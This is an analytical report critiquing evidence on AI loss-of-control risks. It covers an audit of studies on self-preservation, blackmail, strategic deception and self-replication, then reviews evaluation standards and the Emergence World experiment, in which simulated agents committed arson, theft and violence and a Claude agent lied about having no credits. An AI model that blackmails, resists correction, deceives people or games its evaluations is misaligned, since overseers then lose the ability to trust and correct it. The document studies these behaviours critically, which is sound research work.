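Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They did not calculate it from the eight verdicts, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

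For external validity, the raters gave 24 of the 25 results "proceed with caution", one "insufficient" and none "reasonable". They scored the blackmail study for agency, self-preservation and strategic deception, and gave it "caution" for external validity all three times. The raters completely disagreed only once in the audit, on whether the blackmail study measures strategic deception, with one choosing "reasonable", one "caution" and one "insufficient".

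### Why weak evidence is not evidence of low risk

Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties with high external validity. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would let a model try to copy itself onto strangers' computers. If it succeeded, the test would have caused the harm it was meant to predict. The hacking tests of summer 2026 came close to this by accident and produced some of the most realistic evidence available, because real companies were attacked. If nobody can responsibly run the realistic test, the lack of a realistic result is little evidence of whether the model has the ability.

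But this limit does not fully explain the audit's verdicts. Under the scoring rule, a result could be rated "highly plausible" even if its external validity was rated only "caution", as long as the other two ratings were "reasonable". Five of the results supporting a property had reasonable construct validity but fell short of "highly plausible" because their content validity was rated "caution". Researchers can often improve content validity safely, for instance by testing several kinds of deception instead of one.

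Researchers can also test for some dangers safely by checking each necessary step in a closed environment. A clear failure at any step is strong evidence that the model can't complete the whole task. For example, a model that can't rent a server or copy large files can't replicate itself, however well it does everything else. Passing every step separately is weaker evidence that the model could do them all in sequence while people were trying to stop it.

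A result can be weak because a good test found little or because the test was poor. The weak verdicts in the audit mostly reflect poor tests. A poor test has a likelihood ratio close to one, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change what people believe. The flaws in these experiments are no reason to drop the view, held on theoretical grounds, that advanced systems will resist correction, but the experiments also give people who find the theory unconvincing little reason to adopt it. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should pay for better evidence, and warn against both dismissing the risk and short-term alarm.

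### How the audit could be challenged

The researchers chose studies partly for their influence on debates about AI safety, and mostly excluded blog posts and studies of a single model. They acknowledge that this probably favours striking positive findings, but argue that it makes their modest verdict more convincing, since even a favourable selection produced only weak support. This argument holds for the direction of the results but less clearly for their quality, because a dramatic demonstration can become influential without being careful. Studies chosen for rigour might have provided stronger evidence, for or against.

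The ratings are also fairly subjective. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Uuk and colleagues reply that kappa is misleadingly low when most ratings fall into one category, and an alternative measure gave 0.67. But nearly four in five individual ratings were "caution", which is itself a weakness because the scale barely distinguishes one study from another. The raters may also have influenced one another indirectly, because they could see the same AI-generated lists of each study's problems.

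One score seems inconsistent with the researchers' own scoring guide, which gives testing autonomous replication through isolated subtasks as an example of "insufficient" content validity. RepliBench, the study that counted against replication, tested subtasks, yet two of the three raters scored its content validity as "caution". If they had rated it "insufficient", the study would have been classed as "speculative", leaving the positive study uncontested and raising the verdict on replication from "speculative" to "weakly plausible".

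The audit covers models released up to mid-2025, and its verdict on situational awareness already looks dated because later models consider much more readily whether they are being tested. The researchers' definition of situational awareness also includes a model's knowledge of itself, but recognising tests matters most for judging the other experiments.

### Standards for running and reporting tests

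A control condition leaves out the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. Summerfield and colleagues asked for more control conditions in research on scheming. The best control distinguishes between the explanations people disagree about. For example, if critics think a model misbehaved because of one line in its instructions, the useful control is the same test without that line.

Researchers should also report how many prompts they wrote, how many they discarded, how many times they ran each prompt and how they chose the transcripts they published. Without this information, readers can't tell which column of the table above applies. Publishing the plan before the first run lets outsiders check whether anything is missing from the report.

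Judging an AI experiment also requires reading the logs, the full records of what an agent did, and not just its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects cases in which the score was misleading. Some agents passed hacking exercises by finding the answers in blog posts. Others failed because a tool was broken, or because the scoring program counted a refusal as a failure. On a test of airline customer service, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks cut the leading agents' scores for consistent success by nearly half.

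Logs matter even when the score is accurate, because a coding agent that fails through a typing error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. The paper also recommends deciding in advance what a search of the logs is meant to establish. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so a search for them should aim to miss as few as possible, but a claim about how often it happens requires an accurate count.

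A report should name the people, tasks, models and setting that its conclusion applies to. "AI helps novices" is too broad if the study tested American undergraduates with two named models on one kind of task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state this scope and what further evidence they would need to extend it. Its 33 guidelines are for trials that randomly assign people to use AI or not, and they follow five principles. Four are forms of validity long used in social science, and the fifth is that outsiders should be able to see what the researchers did, repeat the analysis and check the findings.

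Some of the guidance addresses problems that older trials rarely had. The guidelines recommend monitoring the comparison group for secret AI use and fixing the model version so that a company's update doesn't change it halfway through the trial. In the laboratory trial with biology novices, participants gained access to GPT-5 only near the end. Fixing the versions would have made the result easier to interpret but even more out of date when it was published.

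The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for claiming a new effect, a $p$-value of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This should reduce false alarms, but a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. Many trials of dangerous abilities are already too small, and missing a real effect may do more harm than raising a false alarm. The paper's other recommendation, to report the size of an effect and its confidence interval, avoids some of this problem because readers can see which effects a trial has not ruled out.

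### The simulated town where agents turned to crime

In May 2026, the start-up Emergence AI reported that AI agents had turned to violence, theft and arson in a simulated town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents and the same rules. A single model ran all ten agents in each of the first four towns, and a mixture of models ran the fifth. The agents could talk, vote, publish blog posts and pass laws, and had to earn credits to recharge their energy. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it. The simulation lasted 15 days.

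The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own announcement, and the survivors from the paper.

| Model running the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The press treated this as a ranking and a warning. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, called the results a cautionary tale for companies adopting autonomous agents. The AI-generated entries in the OECD's monitor went further. One entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), classes the experiment as an incident with "real realized harm", although the only victims were simulated. The monitor had classed the blackmail experiments as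 only a hazard. Another entry, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had the most crime.

The agents' instructions, which Akkil and colleagues published in full, make the crimes less surprising. Each agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, while adding that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool came with an instruction to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The agent serving as conflict mediator had orders to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". This wording suggests a role-playing game in which crime is an available move, so it is doubtful whether the crime count measures a willingness to break rules that matter.

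The instructions can't fully explain the crimes, because the Claude and GPT-5-mini agents received the same instructions and committed almost none. This comparison between models is the experiment's best control, and it shows that the choice of model made a large difference in this game. But every town had both the reward for violence and the role that required conflict, so the experiment can't show how much crime the models would have committed without encouragement.

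Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but published figures from only one run of each, which they considered representative. They make no statistical claims about which model is better. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a smaller version with a newer Grok model, and three runs under identical rules ranged from no crimes to 33. In two of their studies, for which they had raised the rewards for crime, the agent told to manufacture conflict committed 86% to 90% of the crimes. That agent committed only three crimes in the original mixed town, so its role doesn't explain the violence there. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had also designed the safety system they were testing.

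Crime totals should also be compared as daily rates. Grok's town lasted about four days and Gemini's lasted 15, so both had roughly 46 crimes a day. The headline on Angelo's article mentions Grok's crimes and its extinction together, which could lead readers to assume that the agents killed one another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the original logs and concluded that the agents seemed to have died from lack of energy. Every agent in the GPT-5-mini town also died, though that town had only two crimes.

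Claude's record depends on what counts as misconduct. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims of poverty against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases, the most in any town, in which a Claude agent falsely claimed to have no credits when asking others for some. The count exaggerates the difference between towns, because a lie told to five agents was counted five times and all of Claude's flagged deceptions came from about six episodes. Even so, calling Claude the "safest" is accurate only for crimes that agents had specific tools to commit.

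According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers said the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The published log of the Grok town doesn't fit this explanation. One agent punched another within hours of the start, and five of the ten had committed violations by the end of the first day. Time may have mattered more in the Gemini town, where crimes kept accumulating for two weeks.

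Emergence AI also concluded that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others, because Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed town. In the case behind this claim, which Akkil and colleagues describe, a Gemini agent burned down a Claude agent's home twice, and the Claude agent responded by threatening it once and stealing from it twice. Those were its only violations in 4,122 actions. This looks more like retaliation than learning. To tell the two apart, the researchers could have had a scripted character burn down homes in the all-Claude town. If the Claude agents had retaliated there too, they would have done so without learning it from other models.

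The results come from four models, chosen partly for their low cost, in a town where nobody enforced the rules. Few companies will give their agents a tool for punching people, but many might give an agent a target and forbid the easiest way of reaching it. For example, a company might reward a sales agent for every contract while telling it not to mislead customers. This resembles the Influence rule, which rewarded violence and prohibited it in the same passage. Researchers could test the comparison by running the same models as sales agents many times, with and without the reward, and publishing every run.
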